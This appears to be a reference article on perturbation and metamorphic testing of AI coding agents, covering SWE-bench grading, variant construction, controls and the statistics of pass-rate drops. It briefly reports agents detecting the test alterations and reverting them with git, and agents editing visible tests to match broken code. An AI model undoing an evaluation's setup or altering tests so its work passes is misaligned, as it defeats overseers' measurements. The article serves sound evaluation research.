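# Prompt and repository perturbation as a robustness test for AI coding agents

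## What is a perturbation test for an AI agent?

A perturbation test checks whether an AI system still completes a task after testers change something in its input that should make no difference. The testers run the system on the original task and on altered copies, then compare how often it succeeds. Researchers first used the method on models that give one answer to one prompt. They have only recently applied it to coding agents, which work through a whole repository (a software project's files and their history of changes). Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues describe *A Jagged Frontier* (2026) as the first systematic study of its kind that they know of. Drăgoi took up much the same question in the summer of 2026 in a Delft master's thesis, *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?*

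### Agents, scaffolds and task instances

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads files, runs a command or edits code, then uses the result to choose its next step, and repeats this until it stops. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold or harness, supplies the prompts, tools and working environment, executes the model's commands and returns the output.

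Anyone who tests an agent therefore tests a model and a scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of a set of 300 coding tasks with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one. Because the scaffold can change results this much, a finding that a model is robust is incomplete without the name of the scaffold used in the test.

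A task instance consists of a repository at one commit (a saved state of the code), a description of a problem, and the tests that a correct fix must pass. Each attempt at the task is a run, and the full record of the agent's steps is the run's trajectory. Grading is based on the final state of the code and ignores any message from the agent saying it has fixed the bug.

### How SWE-bench decides whether a fix works

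Most perturbation studies of coding agents take their tasks and grading from SWE-bench. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from the public history of 12 popular Python projects. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes that a project's maintainers review) and kept the accepted ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each human fix and dropped every case in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

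The average issue text is 195 words long, and the average codebase has 438,000 lines, of which the human fix changes about 33. So even without any perturbation, nearly everything an agent could read is irrelevant to the fix.

Grading starts from a fresh copy of the repository. The grading program adds the tests from the original pull request, applies the agent's edit, and runs two lists of tests:

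- *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass once someone has fixed the issue. They check that the agent solved the problem.
- *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both before and after the human fix. They check that the agent broke nothing else.

Every test on both lists must pass, and a missing result counts as a failure. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. The agent gets the issue text and the code but not the grading tests, though it can run any tests already in the repository. There is no partial credit, so an edit that fixes the bug but breaks an old feature scores zero, as does an edit that does nothing. The pass rate, called the "resolve rate" in SWE-bench studies, is the share of runs in which all the grading tests pass. Later benchmarks extend the pattern to Java and other languages, to issues that include images and to longer tasks, according to the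 survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026).

The tests themselves are imperfect. OpenAI had professional developers screen SWE-bench and published 500 approved tasks as SWE-bench Verified, but later found serious flaws in that set too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently; 59.4% of them had material flaws in the tests or the description. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation, estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Mahmud and colleagues drew their 54 task instances from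 these two benchmarks.

Such flaws probably affect a perturbation test less than they affect a leaderboard, since the same tests grade the clean and the altered runs, but they still do some harm. A task that no agent can pass cannot show a drop in performance. If the altered text leads the agent to a different but correct fix, an over-strict test can count that fix as a failure. The 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified also found that every frontier model it probed could reproduce some of the reference fixes or task texts from memory. A model that remembers the fix may hardly need the text that the testers changed.

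### The logic of the comparison

If a change to the input does not change the right answer, an agent should succeed about as often with the change as without it. Any larger difference in success rate needs an explanation.

Studies express that difference as degradation, the clean pass rate minus the perturbed one. If an agent passes 18 of 20 clean runs and 15 of 20 perturbed ones, its pass rate falls from 90% to 75%, a degradation of 15 percentage points. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the loss by the clean rate, which here gives a relative loss of about 17%.

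A drop of this kind has several possible causes. It may be due to chance, because agents vary from run to run. The change may have made the task harder or turned it into a different task. Or the agent's behaviour may depend on something that should not matter, which is what the testers want to find out. They can conclude this only after running the agent enough times to make chance an unlikely explanation and checking that the task is still the same. Mahmud and colleagues handle part of this simply, by rewriting a repository's source files but leaving its test files unchanged, so that the definition of success stays the same.

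This reasoning comes from software engineering, where it is called metamorphic testing. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) addresses programs whose output is hard to check. For instance, it is hard to confirm that a route through a large road network is the shortest. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x, so a tester can swap the endpoints and run the program again. If the two distances differ, the tester has found a bug without knowing the right answer. Another example in the paper is a faulty program for solving systems of linear equations. Swapping two equations cannot change the solution, but the program solves a system of three equations correctly and then reports "no solution" when two of them are swapped. Substituting the first answer back into the equations would not have exposed the error,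 because that answer was right.

This scheme fits agents imperfectly. The programs in those examples give the same output every time, so one mismatch proves a bug. An agent can pass a task and then fail it when nothing has changed, so a single failed variant is not enough to prove anything. But testers of agents have an advantage over Chen and colleagues, because they can check each answer separately with the repository's tests, though these are flawed.

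### A running example

Take a small, invented Python library that sends requests over a network. A function in the file `net/timeouts.py` sets how long the program waits for a reply on each attempt, counting attempts from zero:

```python
def retry_timeout(attempt):
    return attempt * 500
```

The calling code, in `net/client.py`, passes the result to a parameter named `timeout_ms`, so the number is in milliseconds. A user files a bug report: the first request gives up immediately. Any wait shorter than one second should become one second, and longer waits are right as they are. Three instructions come with the report:

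1. Keep the function's name and arguments.
2. Add a test for the first attempt.
3. Use only Python's standard library.

The fail-to-pass test checks that `retry_timeout(0)` returns 1000, and the pass-to-pass test checks that `retry_timeout(4)` still returns 2000. Changing one line to `return max(1000, attempt * 500)` is enough to pass both. Neither test checks whether the agent added its own test, so an agent can ignore the second instruction and still pass.

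| Version | What the testers change | Effect on the correct fix |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | None |
| Reordered instructions | The standard-library rule moves to the top of the list | None |
| Login paragraph | The report gains a paragraph about users who cannot log in when their password contains a plus sign, with a note that another team is handling it | None |
| False comment | The line `# timeout in seconds` appears above the `return` | None; the calling code still shows milliseconds |
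| Forbidding instruction file | A new file, `AGENTS.md`, which tells agents how to work in the repository, contains the rule "Do not edit `net/timeouts.py`" | The same line needs changing, but a rule now bars the change |

Reordering is the mildest of these changes. None of the three instructions depends on another, so their order doesn't matter, as it would in "run the tests, then commit". The login paragraph adds true but useless information. The note about the other team is important because, without it, an agent could reasonably conclude that it should repair the login page as well.

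An agent that believes the false comment will write `max(1, attempt * 500)`, intending a minimum wait of one second. The program then waits one millisecond on the first attempt, and the fail-to-pass test fails. It is fair to expect an agent to avoid this mistake because the evidence against the comment is one file away, in `net/client.py`.

The pass rate is not a good measure when the instruction file forbids editing `net/timeouts.py`. An agent that edits it passes the tests but breaks the rule. An agent that stops and reports the conflict fails, though many maintainers would prefer that. An agent could also leave `net/timeouts.py` alone and raise the short waits in `net/client.py`. Users would no longer see the bug, but the run would still fail because the hidden test calls `retry_timeout` directly. For this variant, testers have to decide beforehand which behaviour they want and record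 it separately from the test results.

### Why agents need tests of their own

There was already plenty of evidence that models of code are fragile. Drăgoi cites work in which renaming variables or inserting code that never runs caused models such as code2vec, an early neural network for code, to make wrong predictions on up to 94% of the altered inputs. Those models received one fixed piece of text and returned one answer, so the result may not carry over to agents. There are reasons to expect agents to do better and reasons to expect them to do worse.

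Agents might do better because they can look things up. A model that sees only `net/timeouts.py` with its false comment cannot discover the true unit. An agent can search for the places that call the function, find `timeout_ms`, try out its fix and correct it. Drăgoi ran two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, on 25 Java tasks in original and rewritten form and saw no general drop in success, but cautioned that run-to-run variation was often larger than the effect under study. An agent can even undo the perturbation. Mahmud and colleagues describe a run in which the agent recognised that the code looked obfuscated, checked the commit history, found the alterations in the latest commit and reverted them, so it was in effect working on the clean task when it finished its fix.

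An agent also reads far more text, and any of it may be wrong. Xu and colleagues sort what an agent receives into four sources: the user's request, the procedures and policies it should follow, context carried over from earlier steps, and the descriptions of its tools. Testers can remove something from each source, add something irrelevant, or insert something false, which gives twelve kinds of perturbation. Their coding examples include deleting the error trace from an issue and inserting the history of an unrelated authentication bug, much like the login paragraph above. The four sources do not include source code, which is where the false comment appears and where Mahmud and colleagues make their changes.

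Errors can also build on one another, because each action determines what the agent sees next. In another run that Mahmud and colleagues read, an agent searched the repository for a word from the issue and was misled by decoys, lines of dead code containing that word that the testers had planted. An agent can also make mistakes when checking its own work. One agent ran the tests and saw a failure, but blamed it on a piece of text that the testers had split in two rather than on its own edit, and submitted an incorrect fix.

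It is harder to say how often agents catch such problems. Xu and colleagues examined 30 runs in which one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, failed an altered task after succeeding on the clean one, and found that it rarely questioned the altered input. These runs are good evidence of how a failure unfolds, but they were chosen because they failed, so they are poor evidence of how common failure is. The tasks were also professional and tool-use work rather than repository repair.

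The final pass or fail reveals little about any of this. Xu and colleagues note that a change in final success may stem from how the agent read the goal, which instructions it followed, what context it selected or how it used its tools. A pass can also hide changes in the agent's behavior. Given the login paragraph, an agent might open the login code, spend a dozen steps reading it, run its tests, and only then return to the timeout and fix it correctly. The wasted work would show up only in the trajectory, not in the pass rate.

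## How is a variant built so that the task stays the same?

A variant is an altered version of a task instance, and it is useful only if the fix that was right before the change is still right after it. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent reliability, treats two task descriptions as equivalent if they should lead to the same final state, such as a booked meeting, whatever steps the agent takes. Repository tasks need a looser rule because many different edits can fix one bug. For these tasks, the set of correct edits has to stay the same.

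### Four claims of sameness

Moving an instruction keeps the task the same only if no step depends on an earlier one and no later line overrides an earlier one. The three instructions in the timeout example meet both conditions. But suppose the maintainers add a fourth line, "The new test may use pytest" (a testing tool outside the standard library). If this line comes after the rule to use only the standard library, it reads as an exception. If it comes before the rule, the rule seems to override it, and an agent could reasonably avoid pytest.

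Testers should keep the original order when they can't tell whether it matters. Mahmud and colleagues, for example, swap the two sides of an addition in code only when a tool can work out that both have a type for which order makes no difference. In Python, swapping the sides of `1 + 2` still gives `3`, but swapping the sides of `"a" + "b"` changes the result from `"ab"` to `"ba"`.

Added irrelevant text must not change the request or give away the answer. The login paragraph leaves the request unchanged because of its note about the other team. It would give away part of the answer if it mentioned `net/timeouts.py`, since the bug report never names the file to edit. Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) screen for such leaks in *MUDDLE*, a benchmark of questions about one document placed among others. They have a model try to answer each question from a distractor's title and abstract alone,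 and they discard any distractor that yields the right answer.

A variant can fairly include false text only if the agent can find evidence that refutes it. The parameter name `timeout_ms` in `net/client.py` refutes the comment `# timeout in seconds`. If the parameter were named just `timeout`, neither file would state the unit, and the agent would have to guess it from the fact that 500 seconds is a strangely long wait for a second attempt.

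Testers also have to confirm that the text is false where they put it. *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation* (2025) uses a model to write stock misleading comments, such as one claiming that a conversion to upper case is unnecessary because the text is already in upper case. That claim will be true in some functions. Outdated lines from real projects are easier to verify. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) uses instructions that name a path which a later commit moved, so the project's history shows that the line is wrong and gives the right path.

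When two instructions conflict, the task has a fixed right answer only if a stated rule decides which one to follow. Without such a rule, testers can record whether the agent edits the forbidden `net/timeouts.py` or stops to report the conflict, but they can't call either an error. Under the rule "If the bug report and this file disagree, follow this file and report what you left undone," the agent should leave `net/timeouts.py` untouched and name the conflict in its reply. The usual tests can't grade this, because a correct run fails them. If the rule favours the bug report instead, the one-line fix is correct and the usual tests still work.

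Stating whether the instruction file or the existing code takes priority can reverse which one agents follow. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specifies one coding convention and the existing code uses another. Adding one sentence that gave the existing code priority raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. Without that sentence, it is hard to call an agent wrong for following the instruction file.

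### Checking that rewritten code behaves the same

For rewritten code, sameness has an exact definition. Mahmud and colleagues call a transformation semantics-preserving if it meets these conditions on every possible input:

- The new program returns the same value as the old one or raises the same exception.
- It has the same externally observable effects.
- It halts whenever the old program halts, and only then.

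Nobody can try every input, so in practice researchers require every test in the project's suite to give the same result before and after the rewrite.

They ran this check on three projects: SymPy (12,994 tests), sqlfluff (10,060) and xarray (19,917). They applied each of their 14 kinds of rewrite separately, wherever it fitted, so that any changed test result could be traced to one kind. No test changed its result. They did not repeat the check on the variants they gave to agents, which combine several rewrites, because rewrites that each preserve behaviour must also preserve it in combination. This reasoning holds only if each rewrite is safe in every repository, which three test suites cannot prove.

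The comparison has to include failing tests. In the timeout example, `retry_timeout(0)` must still return the wrong answer, 0, after the rewrite. If it returned 1000, the agent would receive a task that was already solved.

Tests also cover only part of a program's behaviour. Suppose testers rewrite the faulty line as `return min(5000, attempt * 500)`. The test on `retry_timeout(4)` still gets 2000 and the test on `retry_timeout(0)` still fails, so comparing the test results shows no difference. Yet the two versions return different values from `retry_timeout(11)` onwards. Mehtiyev and colleagues cite research in which 29.6% of the SWE-bench patches that passed the tests behaved differently from the developers' own fixes. That figure is for fixes, but tests can miss changes in behaviour caused by a rewrite for the same reason.

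Restricting where rewrites are applied reduces this risk. Even code that never runs can change what a Python program does, for instance when a class inspects its own list of methods. Mahmud and colleagues therefore do not add dead methods to several types of class that might do this, and they skip any place where they cannot establish that a rewrite is safe.

In *REPOMIRAGE*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) check each variant individually. They run the pass-to-pass tests on the rewritten repository to see whether the rewrite broke anything. They then apply the reference fix to the original code, rewrite the fixed code and run the fail-to-pass tests to confirm that a passing solution still exists, although an agent may find it harder to reach.

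### Why the grading tests must stay untouched

Testers leave the grading tests unchanged, because otherwise they could not tell whether a new failure came from the agent's fix or from an altered test. This limits what else they can change. They cannot rename `retry_timeout`, because the hidden test calls it by that name. They should not rename its parameter either, since some caller might pass it by name, as in `retry_timeout(attempt=0)`. The renaming rewrite in Mahmud and colleagues' set changes only local variables and skips any whose name might matter elsewhere.

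The agent can also change tests while it works. It might break `retry_timeout(4)` and then edit the visible test to expect the new value. Xu and Wu, like Mehtiyev and colleagues, therefore restore the original test files before grading. In one of Xu and Wu's runs, an agent replaced the named constants in `Column` with plain strings, and the original tests could no longer import `Column`, although tests adapted to the change could have passed.

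### How a variant goes wrong

A variant that behaves exactly like the original can still be unfair, for example because it contains a hint. Mahmud and colleagues always make the files that the reference fix changes eligible for rewriting and select other files at random. This ensures that the alterations reach code the agent has to work on. But an agent that looks up which files the testers altered may get a short list that includes the file it needs to edit. If a variant helps some runs this way and misleads others, the effects can cancel out and leave the pass rate unchanged.

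A variant may also remove information the agent needs. If testers cut the sentence "Any wait shorter than one second should become one second" from the bug report, the agent no longer has an instruction to return 1000, but the hidden test still requires that value. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) describes the same problem in tests that shorten long inputs. Cutting irrelevant text can help a model while cutting relevant text harms it, so the change in score is the sum of two opposing effects.

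Rewriting a request may also change the task. In *RealSWE* (2026), resolve rates for three models fell by 5.1 to 8.0 percentage points when realistic user requests replaced 381 original problem statements. The style of the requests and the information in them could each account for part of that drop, and the study examines the two separately. Xu and colleagues deliberately remove needed information but adjust the grading to match. The correct answer stays the same, and the agent must ask a simulated user for the missing detail.

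Some variants keep the same correct fix but make it harder to find. Li and colleagues do this deliberately by hiding where imports lead, renaming the file that needs the fix and moving constants into separate data files. These changes raised the average number of files that agents opened from 4.77 to 13.24. A lower pass rate on such variants shows that agents struggle when a fix requires more reading. It is weaker evidence that irrelevant details confuse them, because a human programmer would also need more time.

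The last problem is that the agent may notice the alteration. Mahmud and colleagues found that when a repository contained too many decoys, agents often restored the original code with a command such as `git reset`, which ended the experiment for that run. They therefore limited each type of decoy to five keywords and each keyword to about ten files. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) reports a related weakness, that an agent could easily undo artificial rewrites if it knew more about how the code had changed. Changes that developers might make themselves are less likely to reveal the test. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents after an update, makes realism a design principle and treats random changes as less informative.

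### Controls that isolate a cause

If the pass rate falls when testers add the login paragraph, its topic may have drawn the agent into the wrong files, or the added length may have made the report harder to use. To separate these explanations, testers can run another version with an equally long paragraph on another topic, such as the project's logo. If both paragraphs lower the pass rate equally, the topic is not the cause.

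In *MUDDLE*, Luo and colleagues surround a source document with two or four other documents, either all on the same topic as the source or all on other topics. The off-topic documents are on-topic distractors from other questions, so both kinds come from the same sources and have similar lengths. With two added documents, the median page counts are 84 and 86. gpt-5-mini answered 76.3% of questions correctly from the source alone, 74.8% with four off-topic documents and 70.7% with four on-topic ones, so most of its drop in accuracy came from the added documents sharing the source's topic. The pattern is less clear for the other two models. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for instance, did slightly better with four on-topic documents than with four off-topic ones.

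The equal-length text has to be ordinary text. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that longer input lowers performance even when nothing in it can distract the model. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) traces much of this kind of effect to masking, which hides the extra text from the model but keeps its place in the input. This leaves long gaps that don't occur in training. On a multiple-choice exam, one small model scored 59.1% with no added text and 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) of visible neutral text. It scored 53.9% when the researchers masked that text, and 36.0% when they used blank space instead. Padding the bug report with blank lines could therefore cause the drop that the control is supposed to rule out.

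Researchers can also repeat a neutral passage until it is as long as the text it replaces. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes this method for replacing a model's earlier replies in a conversation, because a short neutral replacement would change their length as well as their content.

False text needs controls of its own. Mehtiyev and colleagues compare an outdated instruction with a corrected version and with a version that omits it. For the false comment in `net/timeouts.py`, the comparisons look like this:

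| Line above `return` | What a higher pass rate than with `# timeout in seconds` would show |
|---|---|
| `# timeout in milliseconds` | A false unit leads to worse results than a true one |
| No comment | The false comment leads to worse results than no comment at all |
| `# timeout for a call` | The false unit does harm beyond the presence of a comment |

The corrected comment alone is not a sufficient control, because it helps the agent by saving it from having to look at `net/client.py`. If the agent passes 80% of runs with the false comment, 90% with no comment and 95% with the corrected one, the false comment lowers the pass rate by 10 points and the corrected one raises it by 5. Comparing only the two comments would give a gap of 15 points and overstate the harm done by the false one.

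Another check is to vary the amount of irrelevant text. If that text causes the drop, four irrelevant paragraphs should usually lower performance more than one. It helps to keep the total length fixed while increasing the share of distracting text. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) did this and found that the performance of the one model tested fell as distractors became denser.

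A stronger perturbation has to use more of the same kind of edit, because the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. When Xu and colleagues altered the tools available to one model, rewriting a tool's description lowered success by 21.1 points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5.3. They suggest that a missing tool is easy to notice, while a tool with a false description still runs without an error. Each figure comes from only 19 altered tasks, and the tasks differed between the two groups.

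Testers also have to prevent other differences from affecting the comparison. Mehtiyev and colleagues ran the three versions of each task at the same time, so that a slow server or a busy machine would affect them all. Xu and Wu had to account for agents' own habits, because an agent that always uses `logging` instead of `print` would seem to obey any instruction file that specified `logging`. They therefore used each pair of conventions in both directions, specifying `logging` in some projects and `print` in others.

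### Random sampling and worst-case search

One bug can have thousands of possible variants, and testers can run only a few. They can draw variants at random to estimate the agent's average chance of success across all the variants they might have drawn, or they can search for the variant the agent is least likely to solve.

Average and worst-case degradation can differ widely. Suppose an agent solves the clean task 90% of the time, does equally well on 19 variants, and solves the 20th only 10% of the time. Its average over the 20 variants is 86%, a degradation of 4 points, while its degradation on the worst variant is 80 points.

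Mahmud and colleagues sample variants at random, without using the agent's results to choose the next one. They describe their estimates as lower bounds on the damage, since an adversary who could learn from those results would do at least as much. But the set of rewrites they sample from includes double negations and strings split in two, which developers rarely write, so ordinary refactoring could well do less harm than they estimate.

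Worst-case testing is suitable when someone is trying to make the agent fail. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* studies code changes that could stop an attacker's agent from finding security flaws. It selects the two most effective rewrites from each of three families and tests them in combination. The results show how far a defender can lower an agent's success rate, but they would be a misleading forecast of how the same agent performs on code that nobody has altered to defeat it.

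Searching for the worst variant also tends to exaggerate the damage, because an agent's results vary from run to run. Suppose an agent solves each of 20 variants 90% of the time. If testers run each variant five times, there is about an 82% chance that the agent will succeed three times or fewer on at least one of them. Reported on its own, that variant would seem to cut the pass rate from 90% to 60% or less. Testers who pick out the worst variant therefore need to rerun it and base their estimate only on the new runs.

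## How is a real drop told apart from chance?

Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of fixing the timeout bug each time it tries. On two runs with the same files, it will pass and then fail 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2) and fail and then pass another 16% of the time, so the two results will differ 32% of the time without any perturbation. A tester who runs the clean task once and then the version with the false comment once has a 16% chance of seeing a pass turn into a failure, even if the comment has no effect on the agent.

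The rate of disagreement peaks at 50% on tasks the agent solves half the time and falls to about 2% on tasks it solves 99% of the time, so most of the noise comes from tasks it solves only sometimes.

### How much identical runs differ

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran six agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times at each of two temperature settings, for 60,000 task runs. Temperature controls how often a model departs from its most likely next token, and at zero the model should always pick that token. For the same agent at the same setting, the pass rates of the best and worst runs through the benchmark differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Pass rates varied even at temperature zero, because rounding and the way servers batch requests still change the model's output slightly.

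Small differences of this kind can decide whether a run passes. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same 93 tokens and then phrased its next step differently. One run searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. The other searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

An agent's average pass rate can stay steady while its results on individual tasks change from run to run. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of one agent with pass rates between 17.3% and 18.7%, yet the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks in at least one run. In *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, one agent attempted 32 test cases five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

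In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on a single task, improving a program that predicts flight delays, and scored the quality of its predictions. When they compared two combinations on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

### The trap of keeping only solved tasks

Testers need tasks that the agent can solve, and an easy way to find them is to run the agent once on every task and keep the ones it passes. If they also use that first run as the clean result, they create a drop that the perturbation did not cause.

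If an agent has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, it will pass about 80 on the first run. If the testers keep only the tasks it passed, its clean pass rate on them is 100% by construction. When the agent tries those 80 tasks again with nothing changed, it will pass about 64. Its pass rate appears to have dropped by 20 points, although its ability is the same.

The size of the false drop depends on the mix of tasks. If the agent always solves half of them and solves the other half 60% of the time, its average is again 80%, but the screening removes tasks only from the second half. The agent then has an average chance of 85% of solving the remaining tasks, so the false drop is 15 points.

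The remedy is to screen tasks with one set of runs and measure degradation with another. Mahmud and colleagues also started from tasks that one model, Claude Opus 4.5, had already solved, but then ran every agent 20 more times on each clean task and calculated degradation from those runs. The new clean pass rates, averaged over four models, ranged from 76% to 89% depending on the scaffold and benchmark. They fell short of 100% partly because the other three models had no role in the screening.

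Testers can also check their whole procedure with a null test, a comparison in which they know nothing differs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a test on two samples from the same model. For a coding agent, testers would run the clean tasks a second time and analyse the results as if they came from perturbed tasks. If the analysis shows a 20-point drop, the procedure is faulty.

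### Why one run per variant is best

The variants of a task may differ in difficulty, so the result of perturbed runs depends on which variants the testers happen to draw, as well as on chance differences between the agent's runs. Testers who can afford only 20 perturbed runs on a task could run 20 variants once each or four variants five times each.

Mahmud and colleagues work out which is better. Each variant gives the agent some chance of success, *p*, and the testers want the average of *p* over all the variants they might have drawn. Two quantities describe the noise, both of them variances (average squared distances from the mean):

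- *b*, the between-variant variance, measures how much *p* differs from one variant to another.
- *w*, the within-variant variance, measures how much single runs of the same variant differ. For one variant it is *p*(1 − *p*), and *w* is the average of this over the variants.

If the agent runs *K* times on one variant, the average of those runs has variance *b* + *w*/*K*. Repetition reduces the second term, because luck evens out, but it leaves the first alone, because an unusually hard variant stays hard however often the agent tries it. With *R* runs in total, the testers can afford *R*/*K* variants. Averaging over that many independent variants divides the variance by *R*/*K*:

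Variance of the estimated pass rate = (*b* + *w*/*K*) ÷ (*R*/*K*) = (*Kb* + *w*) / *R*

The result grows with *K* whenever the variants differ, so the best choice is *K* = 1, one run on each of *R* variants. A single run is an unreliable measure of its own variant, but it is right on average, and the errors shrink when the testers combine many runs.

For example, *b* would be about 0.02 and *w* about 0.14 if the agent solved half the variants about 94% of the time and the other half about 66% of the time, for an average of 80%. The standard error, the typical size of the estimate's error, is the square root of the variance. With these values and 20 runs, the choices compare as follows.

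| Design | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 variants, 1 run each (*K* = 1) | (0.02 + 0.14) / 20 = 0.008 | 8.9 points |
| 4 variants, 5 runs each (*K* = 5) | (0.10 + 0.14) / 20 = 0.012 | 11.0 points |
| 1 variant, 20 runs (*K* = 20) | (0.40 + 0.14) / 20 = 0.027 | 16.4 points |

The testers would need 30 runs at five per variant to match the precision of 20 runs at one per variant.

They would also need to account for the repeated runs not being independent. Treating the 20 runs of the four-variant design as independent would give a standard error of 8.9 points instead of the true 11.0, making the results look more certain than they are. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, includes a correction for this mistake.

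One run per variant is the wrong design for some other questions. It cannot distinguish an agent that solves every variant 80% of the time from one that always solves 80% of the variants and never solves the rest, because both pass about 16 of 20 runs. Testers who want to know whether a particular variant is harmful have to run that variant repeatedly. If the question is whether the comment `# timeout in seconds` misleads the agent, there are no other variants to sample, so all 20 runs should use that comment.

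### How large a drop 20 runs can show

Suppose an agent's true pass rate is 80% both on the clean task and on its variants. With 20 runs per condition, each estimated rate has a variance of 0.16/20 = 0.008. The difference between the two has a variance of 0.016, or a standard error of 12.6 points. About 95% of the time, chance alone produces a difference within 1.96 standard errors of zero, or about 25 points in either direction.

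The fall from 18 to 15 passes in 20 runs, the example near the start of this reference, is weak evidence of a real drop. Mahmud and colleagues use Newcombe intervals, a method for comparing two proportions that works reasonably well with few runs and pass rates near 100%. For that 15-point drop, the 95% interval extends from a gain of 9 points to a loss of 38. If the agent passed all 20 clean runs, it would have to fail at least five of the 20 perturbed runs for the interval to exclude zero. If it passed 16 clean runs, it would have to fail at least ten perturbed runs.

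Even a true drop of 25 points will often go undetected, because half the time luck makes the observed drop smaller than the true one. Planning a test therefore requires a target for power, the probability of detecting a drop that really exists. A common target is 80%. For a fall from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the usual approximation is:

Runs per condition ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

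The constant 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 sets the 80% power. Starting from a clean pass rate of 80%, the formula gives these numbers for one task:

| True drop | Runs needed per condition |
|---|---|
| 40 points | 20 |
| 20 points | 78 |
| 10 points | 290 |
| 5 points | 1,090 |

Detecting a drop half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. Few testers can pay for a thousand runs on one task, so they average over many tasks instead. If 28 tasks each have a standard error of 12.6 points, their mean has a standard error of 12.6/√28, or 2.4 points. With no real drop, the mean change will usually be within about 5 points of zero. This margin is often smaller, because tasks that the agent nearly always passes contribute less noise. The largest mean drop that Mahmud and colleagues report is 6.7 points, and a drop that size on any single task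 would be too small to tell apart from chance.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs a tester needs from how much an agent's pass rate varies between full runs of a 500-task benchmark. The median standard deviation was 1.5 percentage points. Detecting a true difference of 2 points with 80% power takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a difference of 1 point takes about 36. In a perturbation test, nine runs per condition would mean 4,500 attempts on clean tasks and another 4,500 on altered ones.

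Failing to find a drop does not show that there is none. An interval from a gain of 10 points to a loss of 15 is compatible with no effect and with a serious one. To support a claim of robustness, testers should choose in advance the largest drop they would consider unimportant, say 5 points, and check that the whole interval lies within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument* applies such limits, called equivalence bounds, to changes in language models. With 20 runs per condition on one task, no result can meet a 5-point limit, because even an agent that passes all 40 runs has an interval of about 16 points either way.

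### Paired tests when each task has one run

Many studies run each task only once per condition. Researchers can still learn something from these single runs by comparing each task's outcomes across conditions. McNemar's test does this using only the tasks whose outcome changed.

Here is an invented result for 100 tasks:

| | Perturbed run passes | Perturbed run fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean run passes** | 66 | 14 |
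| **Clean run fails** | 6 | 14 |

The pass rate falls from 80% on the clean tasks to 72% on the perturbed ones, a degradation of 8 points. Of the 100 tasks, 14 went from pass to fail and six went from fail to pass. If the perturbation had no effect, each of the 20 tasks that changed would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split of 14 to 6 or a more uneven one would occur 11.5% of the time. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so the drop could easily be chance.

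If the pass rates are still 80% and 72% but only ten tasks changed, nine of them for the worse, the same 8-point drop is good evidence of an effect, because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only 2.1% of the time. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a smaller example of the method, in which one system solves eight problems that another misses and misses one that the other solves. A result at least that uneven would occur by chance 3.9% of the time, even though the comparison covers only 20 problems.

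The test does not show which tasks the perturbation harmed. If an agent with an 80% chance of passing each task ran 100 tasks twice under identical conditions, on average 16 tasks would go from pass to fail and 16 from fail to pass. The trajectories of tasks that went from pass to fail would therefore include many failures that the perturbation did not cause.

Single-run comparisons also have limited power, even on large benchmarks. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) applies McNemar's test to the top thirty entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, comparing each with the next. None of the 29 pairs differs by more than chance could explain. On the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks and entries that vary much more in ability, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs do.

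When there are several runs per task, testers should not enter each run in McNemar's table as if it were a new task. One alternative is a sign-flip test. Testers calculate the average drop for each task, then randomly reverse the sign of some drops, as if swapping the labels "clean" and "perturbed". They repeat this thousands of times and count how often the resulting average across tasks is at least as far from zero as the real one. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) uses McNemar's test for single runs and sign flips grouped by task for repeated runs.

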